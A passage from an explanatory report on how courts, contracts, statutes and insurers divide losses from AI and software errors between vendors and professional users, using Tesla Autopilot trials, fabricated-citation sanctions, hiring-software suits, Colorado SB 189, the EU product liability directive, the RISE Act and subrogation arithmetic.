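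A vendor's liability for the same defect therefore depends on who gets hurt. If drivers were 67% at fault and the carmaker 33% in every crash, and half of the losses fell on the drivers themselves, a carmaker in a state with the bar would pay 16.5% of all losses instead of 33%. Patients like the man with the missed bleed are in the same position as bystanders, but the bar would matter for a professional who sues over their own loss.

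*Mendoza v. Tesla* shows how far a driver's family can get in a state more favorable to such claims. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire truck at 70 mph. His family argued that Tesla's advertising had led him to trust the system too much, and Tesla replied that he had ignored its warnings. The judge called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for a jury. Tesla then settled on confidential terms, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

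### The trials Tesla won

Tesla won the first two Autopilot trials, both in California in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb. In October a Riverside County jury considered a crash in which a Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a palm tree, killing the driver, Micah Lee, and badly injuring two passengers. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million. The jury voted 9–3 that the car had no manufacturing defect.

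Unlike the people in Lee's car, the Miami victims had never agreed to ride in a Tesla. This can't fully explain the different verdicts, since Lee's passengers weren't driving either. The legal theories also differed. The Riverside jurors had to decide whether the car had left the factory with a fault, while the Miami jurors could find that the design was bad even though the car worked as designed. Claims about AI products will usually be of the second kind, because every copy of a program is the same.

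Juries assigned Tesla 0% of the fault in the first two trials and 33% in the third, which the plaintiffs won. Three trials are too few to show how often plaintiffs win or what share of fault a vendor typically bears.

### What software injury cases look like

Few injuries involving AI have produced written court opinions, so Mello and Guha studied cases involving software of all kinds. The 51 decisions fell into three groups. In some, the software managed patients' care or a hospital's resources. In others, a doctor consulted the software before making a decision, as our radiologist did. In the rest, the software was part of a device, such as a surgical robot.

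In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a surgeon in Virginia ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for a patient after an operation. The hospital's ordering software, made by Cerner, set the monitoring to begin the next morning, and the patient suffered brain damage overnight. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. A federal appeals court revived the claim in 2022 because a jury could find that the design of the ordering screen was at fault.

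Lowe could point to a default setting on a particular screen, and the Miami plaintiffs could name three missing features. When a neural network misreads a patient's scan, the patient can point only to the wrong output, not to a specific flaw in the software.

### The defences a vendor can raise

A medical AI company could use several of the arguments in Tesla's appeal. Florida courts judge a design by what was known when the company made the product, so a vendor could defend a 2024 version of its tool by showing that nobody tested on older scanners at the time. Companies also have no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and a vendor could argue that every radiologist knows software makes mistakes.

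Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices have a defence that carmakers lack. Under the **learned intermediary doctrine**, they meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to weigh the risks for each patient. If the triage tool's vendor warned the hospital in the manual that the tool was less reliable on older scanners, the patient in our example probably has no claim for failure to warn, even if nobody passed the warning on to him. If the manual gave no such warning, the vendor can still argue that the radiologist already knew about the problem, or would have read the scan the same way with a warning.

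The doctrine applies to claims about warnings but not to claims about design. A vendor can therefore reduce its liability just by adding a paragraph to the manual, but it is still liable for a tool that it could reasonably have made better. It is less settled whether courts will extend the doctrine to software that isn't a regulated device, though the licence in *Sampson v. HeartWise* had a similar effect.

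Federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, can end a case. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that preemption blocks most injury claims over devices that went through premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device cleared through the easier 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

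Most AI medical devices, including most radiology software, were cleared through the 510(k) route, so preemption would probably not protect the triage vendor. The protection from lawsuits that comes with premarket approval most benefits the makers of the riskiest devices. For them, the regulator's review replaces the safety incentive that liability would have provided, and patients depend on how well the regulator tested the product.

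### When courts see only the lawyer

In legal practice, the professional has so far borne nearly all of the visible loss. Judges have punished lawyers for citing court decisions that AI systems invented. In May 2025, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a court-appointed special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations. The lawyers had used Google's Gemini and two products sold for legal research. In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one of them used ChatGPT to find citations that turned out to be fabricated.

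The vendors were not parties to either dispute. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for checking it, whatever tool produced it, so the judge has no reason to ask how the tool was tested. The payments are penalties, not damages, so the court does not divide fault. The lawyer could sue the vendor afterwards, but suing over $31,000 would cost more than the claim is worth. In a state with the 50% bar, a negligence claim would fail if a jury assigned the lawyer 67% of the fault for not checking.

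Clients may lose more than their lawyers if a false citation causes their case to fail. They would ordinarily bring a malpractice claim against the lawyer, so the vendor is one step further removed from the loss.

### When the vendor is the easier target

In hiring cases, applicants often sue the software vendor instead of the employer. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, says that more than 100 employers rejected him through Workday's hiring software. He sued only Workday. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it some of the work of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 across the country.

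Mobley does not have to prove a design defect under product liability law, because the discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Suing the vendor also saves him from bringing a hundred separate cases. When many customers use one tool for the same kind of decision, the vendor is the only party involved in every decision, so one lawsuit can cover every loss.

Other applicants have brought claims against different parties. In *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in August 2025, a man who says screening software discriminated against him sued the employer but not the software's maker. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a discrimination complaint for a deaf employee against both Intuit, where she had sought a promotion, and HireVue, which supplied the video interview software. None of these cases had produced a division of damages as of the filings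 and rulings described here, and juries in discrimination cases are not always asked to assign percentages of responsibility.

The split hardly matters when the user owns the vendor. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer relied on the algorithm nH Predict to cut off elderly patients' care. A UnitedHealth subsidiary supplied the algorithm. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. If the families can make either company pay, the loss falls on the same group, which then has the full incentive to fix the tool.

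### Claims that leave no public record

Verdicts are a poor sample of disputes because the parties usually settle when they agree on what a case is worth. The cases that reach trial tend to be ones where they disagree or where one side wants a ruling for its own sake. Fortune reports that judges dismissed many of the earlier cases against Tesla and that Tesla settled many others. After the Miami verdict, Tesla settled at least two more cases over deaths, the Mendoza case and one over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The verdict may have made Tesla more willing to pay, but Tesla had also settled cases before 2025. Because the terms are confidential, it is unclear whether the amounts rose.

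This affects any estimate of a vendor's share. Verdicts understate what Tesla bears if it pays generously to settle the cases where its system looks worst, and overstate it if it pays small sums to plaintiffs who cannot afford a trial. Reported medical cases can also omit the software's role, since a patient who doesn't know that software sorted his scan may sue the hospital without mentioning the tool.

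Unreported cases can still affect later ones. Cummings said she knew that Tesla's cars stored annotated video of their crashes because she had seen it as an expert witness in other lawsuits. The plaintiffs in the Miami case therefore knew to look for the video when Tesla did not produce it.

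## Contract terms and statutes that set the split in advance

Juries divide fault after an injury, but vendors and professional users usually agree on a split beforehand, when the user accepts the vendor's terms or signs a licence. Legislatures can also set the split in advance, and some have begun to restrict these contracts.

### What vendors' standard terms contain

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) covers the public terms of 86 generative AI tools, downloaded between January and May 2025. The tools came from a list of the fifty most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track.

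| Term | Tools, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 |
| Rules out whole categories of damages, such as indirect losses | 83 |
| Lets the provider, but not the user, change the terms | 76 |
| Makes the user indemnify the provider | 75 |
| Purports to void negligence claims | 73 |
| Caps or fixes the damages a user can recover | 72 |
| Promises to indemnify the user for copyright claims over outputs | 2 |

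Sixty of the 75 user indemnities apply to any use of the service. Suppose a lawyer relies on one of these tools, and the client loses money, sues the vendor and wins. Under such a term, the vendor can demand that the lawyer repay the damages. In 59 of the 75, the user must also cover the vendor's legal fees. An indemnity this broad removes the safety incentive that damages and legal bills would otherwise give the vendor.

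Only Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot promise to indemnify users over outputs, and a copyright indemnity would not help a doctor whose patient is hurt. Newman and Sawicki call users "copyright crumple zones", adapting Elish's term "moral crumple zone".

Of the 72 damages caps, 24 limit recovery to what the user paid, 7 set a fixed sum between $50 and $500, and 41 combine the two. Adobe Firefly's terms, for example, allow the greater of $100 or three months' payments. Newman and Sawicki suspect that vendors combine them because many tools are free and a court might refuse to enforce a cap of $0. A lawyer who paid $20 a month under a clause like Adobe's could recover at most $100 from the vendor, far less than the roughly $31,000 that the law firms in *Lacey v. State Farm* had to pay.

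Courts would not enforce all of these terms. US courts generally enforce waivers of negligence claims, but many will not make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. Newman and Sawicki point out that companies often use terms they could not enforce, and that these may still discourage people from suing. The two want lawmakers to void the most one-sided terms and consider penalties for companies that keep using them.

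Small practices are the professional users most likely to accept these terms as written. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) warns that even lawyers may treat their own AI agreements as "nonnegotiable".

### How low the caps are

Business contracts for AI have similar caps. Olga Mack, a lecturer at Berkeley Law, compared AI vendors' contracts with ordinary subscription software contracts, using data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. She published the results in two articles, *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, for Stanford's CodeX centre, and *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (2025).

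| Contract term | AI vendors | Subscription software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Indemnifies the customer if a third party claims intellectual property infringement | 33% | 58% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

The two groups differ by only seven points on caps, which could be due to chance, since Mack does not report how many AI contracts TermScout counted. They differ more on the promises that would give the customer a claim. If the triage tool's vendor never promised that the tool would perform as documented, the hospital has less to sue over, however high the cap.

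The 88% figure is widely repeated in a stronger form, that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's fees, but Mack's articles contain no such finding. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) attributes the 88% to an unnamed "recent study" and adds that the caps often limit damages to monthly fees, but later puts the usual cap at annual fees or a modest multiple of them. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* omits the "often" and reports that all 88% cap liability at one month's fee.

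The better evidence suggests that the usual cap is a year's fees. Reworked, a publication about workplace technology, reports that the major AI providers' enterprise terms typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. *AI Insurance Gap*, from the law firm Honigman, also gives 12 months as the usual cap. Under that cap, a hospital that pays $100,000 a year could recover up to $100,000, compared with about $8,300 under a one-month cap.

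### What hospitals and large companies can negotiate

Newman and Sawicki left out enterprise products such as IBM Watson because private contracts govern them. Mack writes that large companies may insist on their own liability terms, while mid-sized buyers often accept the standard ones.

The most detailed figures on what negotiation achieves cover ordinary, low-risk IT contracts, not AI contracts. Legal Evolution, a website about the legal business, used TermScout's data to compare 880 vendors' forms with 289 negotiated agreements.

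| | Vendors' own forms | Negotiated agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's total liability | Almost 97% | Almost 93% |
| Set the cap at 12 months' fees | 51% of those with a cap | 39% |
| Exempt some claims from the cap | Almost 43% | Over 75% |
| Set a separate, usually higher, cap for some claims | Over 6% | Over 32% |

Customers seldom remove the cap, but they often win exceptions to it. More than 40% of the negotiated agreements exempt claims over death or personal injury. With that exemption, the hospital in the missed-bleed case might be able to pursue the vendor for its full $330,000 share.

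Hospitals that buy clinical AI may ask for similar protection. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, parties may agree on higher liability caps for patient harm, or "supercaps" for high-risk uses. Vendors in turn try to exclude errors caused by the hospital's inputs or changes to the model, and any use outside the agreed purpose. In one sample clause, the hospital stays responsible for clinical decisions, but the vendor is liable if the tool misses accuracy targets listed in an exhibit. Our hospital could use that clause most easily if the exhibit set a target for images from older scanners.

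In financial services, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, customers increasingly win an exemption from the liability cap, or a higher cap, for cases where a vendor breaks a ban on training its models on customer data. Law firms like this one describe what their clients ask for and sometimes get, but nobody has surveyed how many hospitals have a higher cap for patient harm.

### Whom the contract binds

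A contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it. The patient never accepted the vendor's terms, so he can sue the vendor for his full loss even if the licence caps the vendor's liability. The licence can still weaken his case indirectly, as it did in *Sampson v. HeartWise*.

The cap takes effect when the professional user tries to recover money from the vendor. Suppose the patient collects the whole $1 million from the hospital's insurer in a state with joint and several liability. The insurer then claims $330,000 in contribution from the vendor, which was 33% at fault, but the hospital's contract caps the vendor's liability at $100,000. If the court applies the cap, the vendor pays 10% of the loss and the insurer bears the other $900,000. The insurer has only the hospital's rights against the vendor, and some contracts waive those rights too.

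The table shows the final split under four versions of the contract.

| Contract between hospital and vendor | Joint and several liability, patient collects everything from the hospital | Several liability, patient collects each share separately |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms | Hospital $670,000; vendor $330,000 | Hospital $670,000; vendor $330,000 |
| Vendor's liability to the hospital capped at $100,000 | Hospital $900,000; vendor $100,000 | Hospital $670,000; vendor $330,000 |
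| Hospital gives up all claims against the vendor | Hospital $1 million; vendor $0 | Hospital $670,000; vendor $330,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor in full | Hospital $1 million; vendor $0 | Hospital $1 million; vendor $0 |

If the contract caps the vendor's liability, the final split depends on which defendant the patient collects from. If the patient collects the whole $1 million from the vendor, the vendor can claim $670,000 from the hospital, and the vendor's cap is irrelevant. The hospital could limit that claim only if the contract capped the hospital's liability too. An indemnity protects the vendor whichever defendant the patient collects from, so it can be worth much more to the vendor than a cap.

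Contribution is a right that comes from statutes or court decisions, not from the contract, so a cap on claims "under this agreement" might not cover it. A cap on all liability probably would.

The arithmetic so far combines the radiologist and the hospital into one party, but many radiologists work for separate practices. A practice that never signed the licence is not bound by its cap, so the practice's insurer could claim back the full $330,000 from the vendor. The vendor might then seek the money from the hospital under the indemnity, in which case the hospital would end up paying for the vendor's error.

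A liability cap may also limit a vendor's promise to indemnify the hospital. According to Honigman, most agreements count indemnity payments towards the cap, so under a $100,000 cap, a vendor that promised to cover every loss from the tool's errors would still pay at most $100,000. When a user who cannot retrain the tool indemnifies a vendor who can, the loss shifts to the user, the opposite of what Landes and Posner recommended.

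### What a cap does to the vendor's incentive

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) describes how customers and vendors argue over liability. Customers argue that an AI coding tool's error is no different from a human programmer's, so the vendor should take responsibility for the work as usual. Vendors reply that the customer's own data and use can cause the error, and that open-ended liability is out of proportion to the fees they charge.

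The triage tool example shows the limits of the argument about fees. Suppose a hundred hospitals each pay $100,000 a year. One $330,000 claim is more than three years of fees from the hospital involved, but the vendor's share of all ten injuries, $3.3 million, is only a third of its $10 million in total fees. If the vendor can set its price to account for these claims, it can afford them in an average year.

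The risk of many claims in one year is a better reason for a cap. Every hospital runs the same software, so one bad update could injure patients in many places before anyone noticed. If forty hospitals each brought one such claim, the vendor would owe $13.2 million without the cap, more than a year's revenue, and $4 million with it. Insurance could cover the same risk, if the vendor can buy it.

The cap also weakens the case for the $2.5 million fix. Suppose the patients collect everything from the hospitals, every injury happens at a different hospital, and the hospitals always claim contribution. The fix prevents five of the ten injuries, and the table shows how much that saves the vendor each year.

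| Vendor's liability to each hospital | Paid without the fix | Paid with the fix | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, 33% share | $3.3 million | $1.65 million | $1.65 million |
| Capped at 12 months' fees, $100,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Capped at one month's fees, about $8,300 | $83,000 | $42,000 | $42,000 |

The vendor would skip the $2.5 million fix in every row, but the cap also makes some cheaper fixes unprofitable. A $600,000 fix that prevented the same $5 million of harm would lose the vendor money only because of the cap.

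With a $100,000 cap and a $1 million loss, the vendor pays the hospital $100,000 for any fault share above 10%, whether a jury assigns it 15% or 60%. Golding's idea of rewarding a careful party with a smaller share doesn't work in that range.

The argument that prices cancel out the split of losses depends on hospitals being able to tell how safe a tool is, so that they can pay more for a safer one or for a higher liability cap. Few vendors in Mack's data even promise that their product matches its documentation.

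### Colorado divides fault and voids some indemnities

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that influences important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's SB 189 replaces a 2024 law that required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. President Trump criticised the 2024 law in an executive order in December 2025. In April 2026 a large AI developer sued to overturn it, and the US Department of Justice joined the developer's case (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). SB 189 drops the duty of reasonable care but adds rules on who pays.

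Those rules apply when someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that the software influenced. The court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer, the law's term for the business that uses the software. The law creates no new joint and several liability. It also voids any contract term requiring one to indemnify the other for the other's own discrimination.

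Suppose job applicants win $1 million over a biased screening tool, and the court assigns 67% of the fault to the employer and 33% to the vendor. Under a broad user indemnity, the vendor could ask the employer to repay the vendor's $330,000 share. In Colorado it could not, so it would keep the incentive that comes from paying that share itself.

The law is less clear about caps. It leaves most commercial terms alone but voids terms that have "the effect" of holding a party harmless, which a low cap could do. Whether a low cap is valid would matter less than usual, because an employer that pays only its own share has no overpayment to recover.

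The vendor is liable under these rules only if the customer used the software in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A vendor could reduce its liability by documenting only narrow uses, but not if it advertised the tool for wider ones. It can still demand an indemnity for uses outside those limits, provided it gave the customer the documentation the law requires, including the tool's known limitations. This condition gives the vendor a reason to be honest about where the tool fails.

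Colorado's rules would not help our patient because the missed bleed is not a discrimination case, though they might if the tool missed more bleeds in one ethnic group than in others. The law's text exempts medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration from sections 1701 to 1706, but the liability rules are in section 1707, although Marmor and colleagues say the law excludes these devices entirely. Section 1707 relies on definitions in section 1701, so a court would have to decide whether the liability rules reach a triage tool.

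### The EU makes the vendor owe the victim everything

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, all 27 member states must write it into national law by 9 December. The directive lists software as a product, whereas American courts still disagree about whether it is one.

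A patient who sues under the directive must prove that the tool was defective and caused the injury, but not that the vendor was careless. If the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court requires, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. These rules would help patients who, as in Mello and Guha's US cases, can point only to a wrong output.

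The directive also bars a third party's act from lowering the liability of the company behind a defective product (Article 13). If the tool was defective and the radiologist was careless too, the vendor still owes the patient the whole $1 million. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone he is responsible for, can reduce the award.

Under Article 12, several liable companies, such as the triage vendor and the maker of a model inside its tool, can each owe the victim the full amount. Article 14 lets the one that pays pursue the others under national law. But if the model's maker has fewer than 50 employees and a low turnover, the vendor can agree by contract to give up its claim against the maker. Like the 1998 US law on implant materials, this exception may keep small suppliers in the market but somewhat weaken their incentive to find defects.

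Article 15 bars contracts from limiting what a company owes the injured person. It does not regulate the contract between vendor and hospital, and the directive leaves contribution between them to national law. If the patient collects $1 million from the vendor, the vendor can seek the hospital's $670,000 share, or the whole sum if the hospital agreed to a full indemnity. If the patient collects from the hospital, the $100,000 cap limits what the hospital can recover from the vendor, unless national contract law overrides the cap.

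Patients may well prefer to sue the vendor, since they would not have to prove negligence. The patient's health insurer could also sue the vendor, because Article 5 allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights. A contract between the vendor and the hospital cannot limit those claims.

A hospital also takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a vendor's tool outside the vendor's control and puts the new version into service. Hospitals that retrain a vendor's model on their own scans might therefore owe much more than they expect.

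Vendors still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defence would not help our vendor, because testing on images from older scanners would have revealed the problem. A vendor also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its failure to supply a safety update for software it still controls.

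The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for professional purposes. A client who loses a lawsuit because a lawyer's AI tool invented a citation would have no claim under it.

### The proposed RISE Act would remove the vendor's share

A bill before the US Congress would shift losses away from AI developers. The US Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when "learned professionals" use them to serve clients. These are licensed professionals who exercise independent judgment, such as doctors and lawyers. The protection would override state law.

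Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025. It was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, performance and limitations. It would also have to publish the model specification, including any hidden instructions that shape the product's answers. It could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave a written reason for each. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the known ways the product fails. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

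The table applies each law to a $1 million loss with the same 67–33 fault split, assuming the vendor qualifies for the RISE Act's protection, everyone can pay, and the hospital has not indemnified the vendor.

| Law | Vendor pays | Professional user pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, discrimination cases only, several liability | $330,000 | $670,000 | $0 |
| EU, victim collects from the vendor | $330,000 | $670,000 | $0 |
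| EU, victim collects from the user, vendor's liability capped at $100,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| RISE Act, state with joint and several liability | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| RISE Act, state with several liability, if juries can still assign fault to the vendor | $0 | $670,000 | $330,000 |

The bill's supporters argue in its findings that uncertainty about who is liable for AI errors slows the adoption of useful tools in medicine, law and finance. They add that professionals cannot meet their existing duty to understand the tools they use if developers keep the tools' limitations secret.

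Economic models give that case some support. Hay and Spier found that users should bear the loss when they can judge a product's safety and pay for the harm. The RISE Act would try to meet the first condition by making protection from liability conditional on disclosure. A hospital that could see how often the triage tool missed bleeds on each type of scanner might pay more for a better tool.

But the bill requires developers to disclose only the limitations they know about. A vendor that tested its tool on older scanners and got bad results would have to publish them, while a vendor that never ran the tests would have nothing to report and would keep its protection unless a court found the omission reckless. The bill also measures a model card against those of other companies in the industry, so if none of them tests on older scanners, the standard is low.

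A vendor that discovers a serious new flaw has 30 days to update its documents, but it does not have to fix the flaw. If it misses the deadline, it loses protection only for later harm that the missing update caused. The warning could also make the radiologist look more careless for relying on the tool, which would shift more of the blame to the radiologist, who cannot fix the flaw.

The protection applies only when a professional uses the product. A vendor could be sued over a tool that reads scans on its own, but not over one that gives the same readings to a hurried radiologist. This gives companies a reason to keep a human in the process, whether or not that person has time to catch mistakes.

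Honigman objects that the market already expects customers, who have the least control over the technology, to absorb the losses. The RISE Act would write that result into federal law, and hospitals would find it harder to negotiate away vendors' protection than to negotiate a higher liability cap.

A rival bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. It would also restrict developers' use of contract terms to limit their liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025.

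Doctors have their own reason to oppose the RISE Act, because it would leave them with the vendor's share of the loss. If Congress passed it and states gave physicians the protection the American Medical Association wants, the patient with the missed bleed could not sue the vendor or the radiologist. He could sue only the hospital, and he might have to prove that the hospital itself had done something wrong.

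## Whether insurers pursue the vendor

After a malpractice insurer pays for a missed bleed, it must decide whether to pursue the vendor for the vendor's share. If it doesn't, and the patient has already collected everything from the hospital, the vendor pays nothing for its share of the fault. The insurer's decision therefore strongly affects *r*, the chance that a claim reaches the vendor, in the formula for the vendor's expected payment.

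Two kinds of insurer could bring a claim against the vendor. A first-party insurer covers its policyholder's own losses. For example, the patient's health insurer pays for his treatment and can then use his rights against whoever injured him. A liability insurer covers what its policyholder owes to others. The hospital's malpractice insurer pays the patient and can then use the hospital's right to contribution or indemnity from the vendor.

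The health insurer has a stronger legal position than the malpractice insurer, because it takes over the claim of a patient who did nothing wrong. The malpractice insurer takes over the claim of a party that was itself at fault, so it can usually recover no more than the vendor's share of the loss. The hospital's contract with the vendor may reduce that amount further.

### Why an insurer sues when its customer would not

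*Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2017) works out the best subrogation terms for people who buy first-party insurance. In its basic model, an accident happens with probability *p* and causes harm *h*. Suing the injurer costs *k* and wins damages of *h* with probability *q*. The policyholder dislikes risk, and the insurer charges a premium that just covers its expected costs.

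The best policy pays the full loss straight away and lets the insurer keep whatever it wins in a suit. The insurer sues whenever the expected recovery, *qh* (the chance of winning times the loss), is more than the cost of suing, *k*. If *p* is the chance of an accident, the premium falls by *p*(*qh* − *k*). Suppose a patient has $300,000 in medical bills, a suit would cost $100,000, and the chance of winning is 40%. The suit brings in $120,000 on average, a gain of $20,000 after costs. A patient who paid for the suit himself would have a 60% chance of losing $100,000, so he might sensibly decline. An insurer with thousands of policyholders can ignore that risk. If one policyholder in a thousand has such an accident each year, everyone's annual premium falls by $20.

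Subrogation therefore leads to more lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell point out that these deter harmful conduct but add to society's legal costs, and they do not weigh the two effects against each other. For injuries in the United States, the increase in lawsuits is probably smaller than in their model, because patients' lawyers usually work for a percentage of the recovery and cover much of the cost of the suit.

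The best terms change when a policy covers only part of the loss, either to keep the policyholder careful or because claims are expensive to process. The policyholder should then receive some of the winnings, and the insurer should even bring some suits that lose money on average, because a win repays the policyholder for some of the uncovered loss. But an insurer left to decide for itself would drop some suits worth bringing. If it had to hand over a fifth of the winnings in the example, it would expect to keep only $96,000 from a suit that cost $100,000.

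The law also limits what first-party insurers can recover. US courts generally do not let them keep damages for pain and suffering, and under the "made whole" rule a policyholder with uncovered losses is paid before the insurer. Even so, insurers collect a lot where claims are common. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study in which car insurers' subrogation income equaled 27% of what they paid out for collisions.

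### The malpractice insurer's calculation

Polinsky and Shavell's model does not cover malpractice insurers, which pay for harm their own policyholders helped to cause. These insurers make a similar comparison, but they use the vendor's share of the harm instead of the full harm.

Suppose the insurer has paid our patient the whole $1 million and the vendor's share is $330,000. Suing the vendor would cost $250,000 and have a 40% chance of success. The expected recovery is $132,000, so the insurer would lose $118,000 on average by suing. It therefore does not sue, and the vendor pays nothing. The table changes one assumption at a time.

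| Assumption changed | Expected recovery | Cost of suit | Does the insurer sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $132,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Chance of success is 80% | $264,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Vendor's share is 67% | $268,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Patient's loss is $2 million | $264,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Suit costs $100,000 | $132,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The patient's health insurer might not do better. If it had covered $600,000 of medical costs and could hold the vendor jointly liable for all of it, the claim would be worth $240,000 at the same odds, slightly less than the cost of suing. The insurer could also pursue the hospital more easily, or ask the patient to repay it out of his award.

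Insurers do sue manufacturers over single accidents of about this size. Liberty Insurance is seeking $456,000 from Broan-NuTone over a house fire it blames on a bathroom fan (Romero, 2026, *$456K bathroom fan fire puts Broan-NuTone in insurer's crosshairs*). A Wisconsin insurer is seeking $301,936 from Amazon over a coffee maker (Romero, 2026, *Insurer chases $302K from Amazon over coffee maker fire*). At a 40% chance of success, the coffee maker claim would be worth about $121,000, so that insurer presumably expects better odds or a much cheaper case. Both insurers can claim the whole loss instead of a third of it. They also blame one component, a thermostat or a thermal safeguard, which is easier to argue about than a neural network's training data.

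Polinsky and Shavell argue that insurers can run these cases cheaply because they bring many of them and already know how large the loss was and how the policyholder behaved. For a missed bleed, that knowledge covers only half of the dispute, because the malpractice insurer has the hospital's records but the vendor has the test results.

The model leaves out settlement, which can make a claim more valuable. With expected damages of $132,000, an insurer whose suit cost $100,000 would expect to net $32,000 at trial and would accept any offer above that. A vendor with $150,000 in defence costs would pay up to $282,000 to avoid trial. If the two sides split the difference, they would settle for $157,000. If the suit cost the insurer $250,000, it would have little leverage, because the vendor could work out that the insurer would lose money by going to trial.

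### How many claims make a lawsuit worthwhile

Much of the work in suing the vendor is the same for every patient. Suppose $200,000 of the $250,000 is spent showing that the tool was defective on images from older scanners, and $50,000 showing that an earlier diagnosis would have helped this patient. An insurer with several such claims pays the $200,000 only once.

| Claims in one lawsuit | Cost | Expected recovery | Expected gain |
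|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $132,000 | –$118,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $264,000 | –$36,000 |
| 3 | $350,000 | $396,000 | $46,000 |
| 10 | $700,000 | $1,320,000 | $620,000 |

The amount the vendor pays now depends on how the hospitals' insurance is spread among companies. If five insurers each cover two of the year's ten injuries, none of them sues. If two insurers each cover five, both sue and the vendor expects to pay $1.32 million.

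Pooling also changes what the $2.5 million fix is worth to the vendor. With two insurers, the fix would leave five injuries, perhaps three at one company and two at the other. Only the insurer with three would still sue, and the vendor's expected damages would fall to $396,000. The fix would save the vendor $924,000, still well below its cost, compared with $660,000 if both insurers kept suing over every injury.

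A liability cap can make suing the vendor unprofitable however many claims the insurer pools. If the hospital's contract limits its recovery from the vendor to $100,000, each claim is worth $40,000 on average, which is less than the $50,000 the insurer must spend on each patient.

### Ninety-seven small claims against Blackbaud

In 2020 hackers stole donors' personal data from Blackbaud, a company that hosts fundraising records for charities and schools. Insurers reimbursed 97 of its clients for lawyers, investigators, notices to donors and credit monitoring. Travelers paid more than $1.5 million, and three other insurers together paid more than $600,000. That is an average of about $22,000 per client, too little to justify a lawsuit over any one of them.

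The insurers used their policyholders' rights to sue Blackbaud for breach of contract. A Delaware trial court dismissed the case because the complaints combined the claims instead of setting out facts for each client. In February 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc.*, Chief Justice Seitz (2026) wrote that the insurers had done enough by identifying the clients, the identical contract they had all signed, the shared breaches and the similar expenses. Blackbaud controlled its own systems and knew what data the hackers had reached, so it could defend itself, and it could ask about each client during discovery.

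The ruling only allows the case to continue, and Blackbaud can still argue that its contracts limit what it owes. Davis's *Cyber Insurance Subrogation Claims* reports that the contracts cap damages at $25,000 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, and exclude indirect losses. The average payment would fit under that cap, so the dispute may depend on whether a charity's legal bills count as indirect losses.

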